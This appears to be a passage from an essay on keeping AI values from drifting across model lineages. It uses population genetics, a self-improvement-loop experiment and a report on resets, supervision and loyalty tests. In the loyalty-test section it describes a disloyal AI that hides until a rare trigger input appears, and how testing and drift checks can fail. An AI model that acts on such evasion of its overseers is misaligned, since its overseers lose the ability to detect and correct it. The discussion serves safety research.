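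Readers of the talk raised the serious objection that cooperation need not include everyone. Companies keep agreements and care about their reputations, but a world that contained only companies would have no value. People have long cooperated with one another while treating other animals badly. Someone in the same discussion replied that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and claimed only that it can and that it did in human evolution. That is a much weaker claim, and it rests on a single species whose members were roughly equal in power.

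The other objection is that caring about a friend differs from finding friendship useful. People drop useful habits when something else works better. An AI system that deals honestly only because others would otherwise refuse to trade with it could stop as soon as it no longer needed them, without any retraining or drift. If it valued honesty for its own sake, that value could persist after competition ended for as long as the lineage copied it accurately, although competition would no longer select against dishonest successors.

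## Testing and resetting in place of competition

Competition is only one way to remove a dishonest successor. A developer can also test every new version and discard the dishonest ones, or someone can replace a system with an earlier copy. In the model of one lineage, the average departure from the original value settles at $b/k$, the transmission bias divided by the correction strength. This holds whether the correction comes from rivals, breeders, cell repair or testers.

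A process that replaces competition needs a reference that defines what counts as a departure, a way to detect departures, and a way to undo them. Undoing them is fairly easy with software, since developers can keep every old version. Detecting them is harder, and biologists have worked out when natural selection fails to do it.

### When selection is too weak to matter

A slightly harmful variant can take over a population by luck. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives the chance that a single copy eventually does so, in a population of $N$ members with one copy of each gene:

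$$u(s) = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

Here $s$ is the variant's fitness advantage, which is negative if the variant is harmful. As $s$ approaches zero, $u$ approaches $1/N$, the chance for a neutral variant.

| Effect on fitness | Chance of takeover, $N = 100$ | Chance of takeover, $N = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1% | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| None | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| −0.1% | 0.009 | 4 in a trillion |
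| −1% | 0.003 | practically zero |
| −5% | 5 in a million | practically zero |

In a population of 100, a variant that lowers fitness by 0.1% takes over about nine tenths as often as a neutral one, so selection barely affects it. A variant that lowers fitness by 5% is fifty times as harmful but almost 2,000 times less likely to take over. *Molecular clock in neutral protein evolution* points out that a harmful variant's chance of taking over falls exponentially with population size. In a population of 10,000, even a 0.1% disadvantage is enough to keep a variant from taking over.

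The usual rule of thumb, stated in *The Case for Junk DNA*, is that a variant behaves like a neutral one if its effect on fitness is smaller than $1/N$ in either direction. $N$ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift equally fast, and it is typically much smaller than the number of living individuals. The boundary is gradual. According to *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, selection determines the outcome when $N$ times the effect is far above 10, and chance determines it when the product is far below 1. The geneticist Tomoko Ohta argued that many mutations fall in between, and biologists call these nearly neutral.

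Comparisons between species give the theory qualified support. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* measured the share of each species' genetic variation that changes its proteins. A high share is a sign that selection has failed to remove harmful mutations. Across all species, this share had no significant relationship with population size. Once the researchers accounted for whether a species reproduces sexually, the share was higher in smaller populations, and higher in asexual species than in sexual ones.

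### The drift barrier

Weak selection limits how good a trait can become, as well as how well a population can keep it. Suppose that mutations improve or worsen a trait in small steps, and that worsening steps arise ten times as often as improving ones. By the formula above, a step that raises fitness by $s$ takes over $e^{2(N-1)s}$ times as often as one that lowers it by the same amount. Improvement and damage balance when

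$$e^{2(N-1)s} = 10 \qquad\text{or}\qquad s = \frac{\ln 10}{2(N-1)}$$

This threshold is about 1.2% for $N = 100$ and about 0.012% for $N = 10{,}000$. Improvements worth more than the threshold accumulate, while smaller ones are lost because damage is more frequent.

Improvements usually become smaller as a trait approaches perfection. Suppose errors in copying DNA reduce fitness by 8% and each improvement halves the loss. In the population of 100, improvements worth 4% and 2% will spread, but the next is worth only 1%, so the loss stays at around 2%. In the population of 10,000, the loss keeps halving until it is about 0.016%. Biologists call this limit the drift barrier.

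They developed the idea to explain why organisms still have mutations when most mutations are harmful. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* reports Michael Lynch's estimate that, in sexual species, the disadvantage of a variant that raises the mutation rate roughly equals the harm done by the extra mutations it causes in one generation. Later generations add little because most of those mutations soon end up in individuals without the variant. If the variant causes one extra harmful mutation in every ten offspring, and each mutation lowers fitness by 1%, the disadvantage is 0.1%. As the table shows, selection would eliminate such a variant from a population of 10,000 but have little effect on it in a population of 100.

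Mutation rates per letter of DNA vary about a thousandfold between species, and they tend to be lower in species with larger populations, as *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) predicted. The drift barrier may also limit other traits. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* cites a finding that enzymes outside a cell's central metabolism are on average about thirty times less efficient than those within it, possibly because selection on them is weaker. *A narrow range of transcript-error rates across the Tree of Life* states that nobody has yet found a cellular feature that selection has refined to its physical limit.

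Not everyone accepts that the barrier explains mutation rates. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* argues that selection holds the rate above the barrier, possibly because some mutations are beneficial and proofreading uses time and energy. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* finds it unclear whether the barrier explains differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates, whose population sizes vary much less. The arithmetic of the barrier is not in dispute, but a trait may stop short of perfection for other reasons.

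### What a test can detect

When developers test a single lineage, chance comes from which questions they ask, not from which individuals leave descendants. Suppose a model misleads users in 5% of test conversations and its successor does so in 6%. With 100 independent conversations for each version, the standard error of the difference between the measured rates is about 3.2 percentage points, so the test can't reliably detect the one-point rise. The developers would need about 4,200 conversations for each version to make that rise equal to two standard errors.

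Doubling a population halves the smallest disadvantage that selection can act on, but a developer who wants a test to detect a change half as large needs four times as many questions. This is because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of questions.

The version that developers compare a new model with matters as much as the size of the test. Suppose that a model misleads users in 5% of conversations, that each update adds half a percentage point, and that developers reject a new version if its rate is at least six points higher than the previous version's. Almost every update will pass, and after 20 updates the rate will be about 15%. A comparison with the original would probably reveal the problem by then. If developers compare each version only with the one before it, the correction strength is close to zero however often they test.

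### Language models that keep their own improvements

A recent experiment shows what happens when a weak test decides which changes survive. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let small language models rewrite their own instructions. Most runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types, and solving school mathematics problems. One generation went as follows:

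1. The model read its current instruction, a description of the task and four of its own mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction.
2. The program scored each version on a small set of test items, the same ones in every generation.
3. If the best new version scored higher than the current instruction, it became the current instruction.

In some runs, the researchers also scored every version on 600 held-out items that were not used to choose between versions. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was a single bare sentence. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the new versions changed these figures little.

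Choosing the best of several noisy scores favours versions that were lucky, an effect called the winner's curse. If four rewrites are equally good and the chance errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, the highest score will on average be about 5.8 points too high. Hu and Tang measured the effect in a larger set of runs, for which they had written down their hypotheses in advance. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

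They also restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a good instruction instead of a bare one, which is closer to the problem of keeping a value that is already in good condition. Each figure below is an average of four runs.

| Task and number of test items | Gain according to the test | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Question types, 16 items | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| Bank messages, 16 items | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
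| Question types, 256 items | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Bank messages, 256 items | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

#### The parallel with nearly neutral mutations

Hu and Tang compare this process with the spread of nearly neutral mutations. A harmful rewrite can replace a better instruction if the harm is small compared with the noise in the test, just as a harmful mutation can take over if its disadvantage is small compared with $1/N$. They prove that if all rewrites are equally harmful and every generation uses fresh test items, accuracy declines steadily even though every accepted change looks like an improvement.

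If each rewrite lowers accuracy by 3 points and the noise is in the middle of the measured range, the best of four rewrites scores higher than the current instruction in about 65% of generations with 16 items and 18% with 256. Accuracy falls by an average of 2 points per generation with 16 items and half a point with 256.

The real loops did not decline like this. On the bank messages, loops with 16 items ended only 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, well within chance, while their own scores rose by 12.5 points. The loops may have held steady because they used the same items again and again. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later rewrites have to beat that score, so harmful ones get through less often. This makes the loop stable, but only by keeping whichever instruction was lucky. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though they didn't isolate its effect.

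Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help overall. Using a standard significance test lost 7 and 12 points of the available improvement in two settings. That is a serious loss for a developer who wants better performance, but one who wants a value to stay as it is might accept it, because wrongly rejecting a change then does less harm than wrongly accepting one.

An independent check helped more. It scored the first and current instructions on 64 items that the loop never used, which removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The check took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop normally uses. A developer would need a few hundred items to measure gains of a few points.

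Hu and Tang measured task accuracy, not values, and only a written instruction changed. Their tasks had definite right answers, but whether a model was right to refuse a request is often a matter of judgement. A test of values would therefore have the judge's errors as well as the same sampling noise. The statistics of choosing changes by a noisy score do carry over to values.

### Resets, supervision and loyalty tests

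In the Forethought report on lock-in discussed earlier, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose checks that an institution could use to preserve its goals for a very long time. Generally, they would give less power to systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and more to systems that have changed little.

An institution can reset a digital system to an earlier saved state at any time. With the bias and noise of the earlier worked example, a lineage that resets every ten generations stays within 0.1 of its starting value on average, compared with a departure of 1.0 after 100 generations without resets. Frequent resets also make testing easier, because testers need to consider only short histories. But a reset system loses what it has learned, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that nobody can reset every system constantly and still act competently. The system will need notes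 from before the reset. Agents have continued a weaker agent's drift, which suggests that such notes can carry drift across the reset.

Systems that need long experience would work under others that have less. For an engineering project, testers would look for the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it the necessary skill, and check the result thoroughly. The resulting engineer system could then think about its problem for as long as necessary, while copies of it that had spent much less time on the problem approved every new design. The supervisors would need to be able to stop catastrophic actions, but not to judge whether each action is the best one.

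Testers would check a system's loyalty by simulating situations it might meet, with extra weight on crises. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if the testers are at least as capable as the system, they can recognise and remove any clue that would reveal the test. Some situations cannot be simulated, though. For example, a disloyal system could wait for the solution to a mathematical problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, and misbehave only when it saw one. The proposed answers are to supervise a system closely whenever such an input appears and to examine its internal computations for signs of its intentions. Testing can also corrupt the testers, since they see the same material. If even a few of them noticed a change, they would need to reset everyone.

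An institution could apply these checks in two ways. Every supervisor could know the goal and check other systems against it, or a central authority could interpret the goal and supervisors could check only that other systems intend to follow that authority. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman tentatively prefer the second way for complicated goals, because a loyal system would ask the authority about unfamiliar cases and different parts of the institution would not come to interpret the goal differently. A single interpreter would be a single point of failure, so they suggest having several who settle their disagreements before answering.

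#### How to recognise drift

A system that has learned something new may change its mind for good reasons, so a check has to separate learning from drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs of drift:

- The original values were so clear that any sensible listener would see that the new judgement contradicts them.
- A less informed version of the system, given a short and accurate summary of the new judgement, is confident that it breaks a rule that should never be broken.
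- The judgement depends on something that should not matter, such as the order in which the system heard the arguments.

These signs would probably reveal large or erratic departures, but a small shift in many judgements breaks no clear rule and may not show up in a summary. The third sign reveals random variation but not a bias that every copy shares, because the copies will then agree whatever the order of the arguments. A small, shared bias is the hardest departure to detect with all three signs, and it moves a lineage furthest over many generations.

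#### Checks that weaken one another

Using several checks at once provides a backup if one fails, but it also has a less obvious drawback, and cells show both. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes an experiment in which researchers removed one DNA repair system from asexual populations. Lower mutation rates soon evolved anyway, which suggests that the remaining systems had spare capacity. But selection acts only on the total error rate, so when one repair system improves, selection on the others weakens.

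Suppose two independent checks each miss 10% of bad updates, so that 1% get past both. If developers improve the first check until it misses only 1%, the second could stop working and the total would still be 1%. Nobody would notice until the first check failed, and then every bad update would get through. Developers can avoid this by testing each check separately, for example by planting known bad updates that only that check can see.

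#### The warnings

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that repeatedly resetting minds and testing them in simulated crises would be seriously wrong if the minds were human, and that AI systems may also have interests that matter morally. They think people might be able to design systems that this treatment would not harm, but they do not try to settle the question, partly because they also want to know what an unscrupulous institution could do.

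Testing and resetting can also block changes that people want. Reflection and new knowledge alter values too, and a reset undoes changes brought about by a good argument along with accidental ones.

### Does stability require choosing values?

Competition acts on values without anyone deciding what they should be, since the variants that spread are simply those that leave more copies. A test has no such built-in standard. If people end competition and want to avoid drift, someone has to supply a reference, and this looks like choosing values for the whole future. How much they have to choose depends on what they want to keep:

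| Aim | Reference | What the check has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the present state | The dispositions that systems have now | Detect small departures in every disposition |
| Preserve a procedure for change | Rules about how values may change | Distinguish changes that came through the procedure from all others |
| Rule out a few outcomes | A short list of things that must never happen | Almost never fail, even in rare situations |
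| Accept drift | None | Nothing |

**Preserving the present state** requires little thought about what is good, but it needs the most demanding check. If developers test 1,000 dispositions in each new version and count a difference of more than two standard errors in either direction as a departure, they should expect about 46 false alarms per version. Raising the threshold to four standard errors almost eliminates false alarms, but a real departure must then be twice as large to be detected. This option also preserves unrecognised mistakes, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count the permanent adoption of bad values among possible existential catastrophes.

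**Preserving a procedure** avoids this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it may be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Values could then change a great deal without counting as drift. But checking for drift then requires examining how each change came about. If AI systems select the news that voters read, every vote could follow the rules while the outcome reflects the systems' bias. Keeping the procedure sound may therefore require much the same supervision as keeping a fixed set of values.

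**Ruling out a few outcomes** requires the least agreement, since groups that disagree about almost everything may all want to prevent weapons that could destroy civilisation. Departures are usually large, so they are easier to recognise than a slight loss of honesty, but a single failure may be final. If systems make 10,000 dangerous decisions a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a catastrophic one that the checks miss, the risk is about 1% a year and 63% over a century. Testing could hardly show that the rate is below one in a million, since that would take about three million trials without a failure.

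**Accepting drift** avoids the choice only for a while. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. A society that wanted to keep drifting would have to prevent any group from fixing its own values permanently, which again means ruling out an outcome and maintaining a check.

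Ending competition without drift requires some choice of values, but a rule about how to make decisions settles much less than a list of correct decisions. Even such a rule contains values, because somebody has to decide who takes part and which kinds of persuasion are allowed. The choice would matter less if careful reflection led everyone to similar conclusions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is possible, for instance if there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Preserving the freedom to reflect might then be enough, although nobody could confirm in advance that views would converge.

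People also don't have to decide everything at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a society that first makes itself stable for a few decades, then becomes more stable over centuries as it grows more confident about what it wants. This leaves time to correct early mistakes, as long as the first checks do not prevent people from changing the reference.
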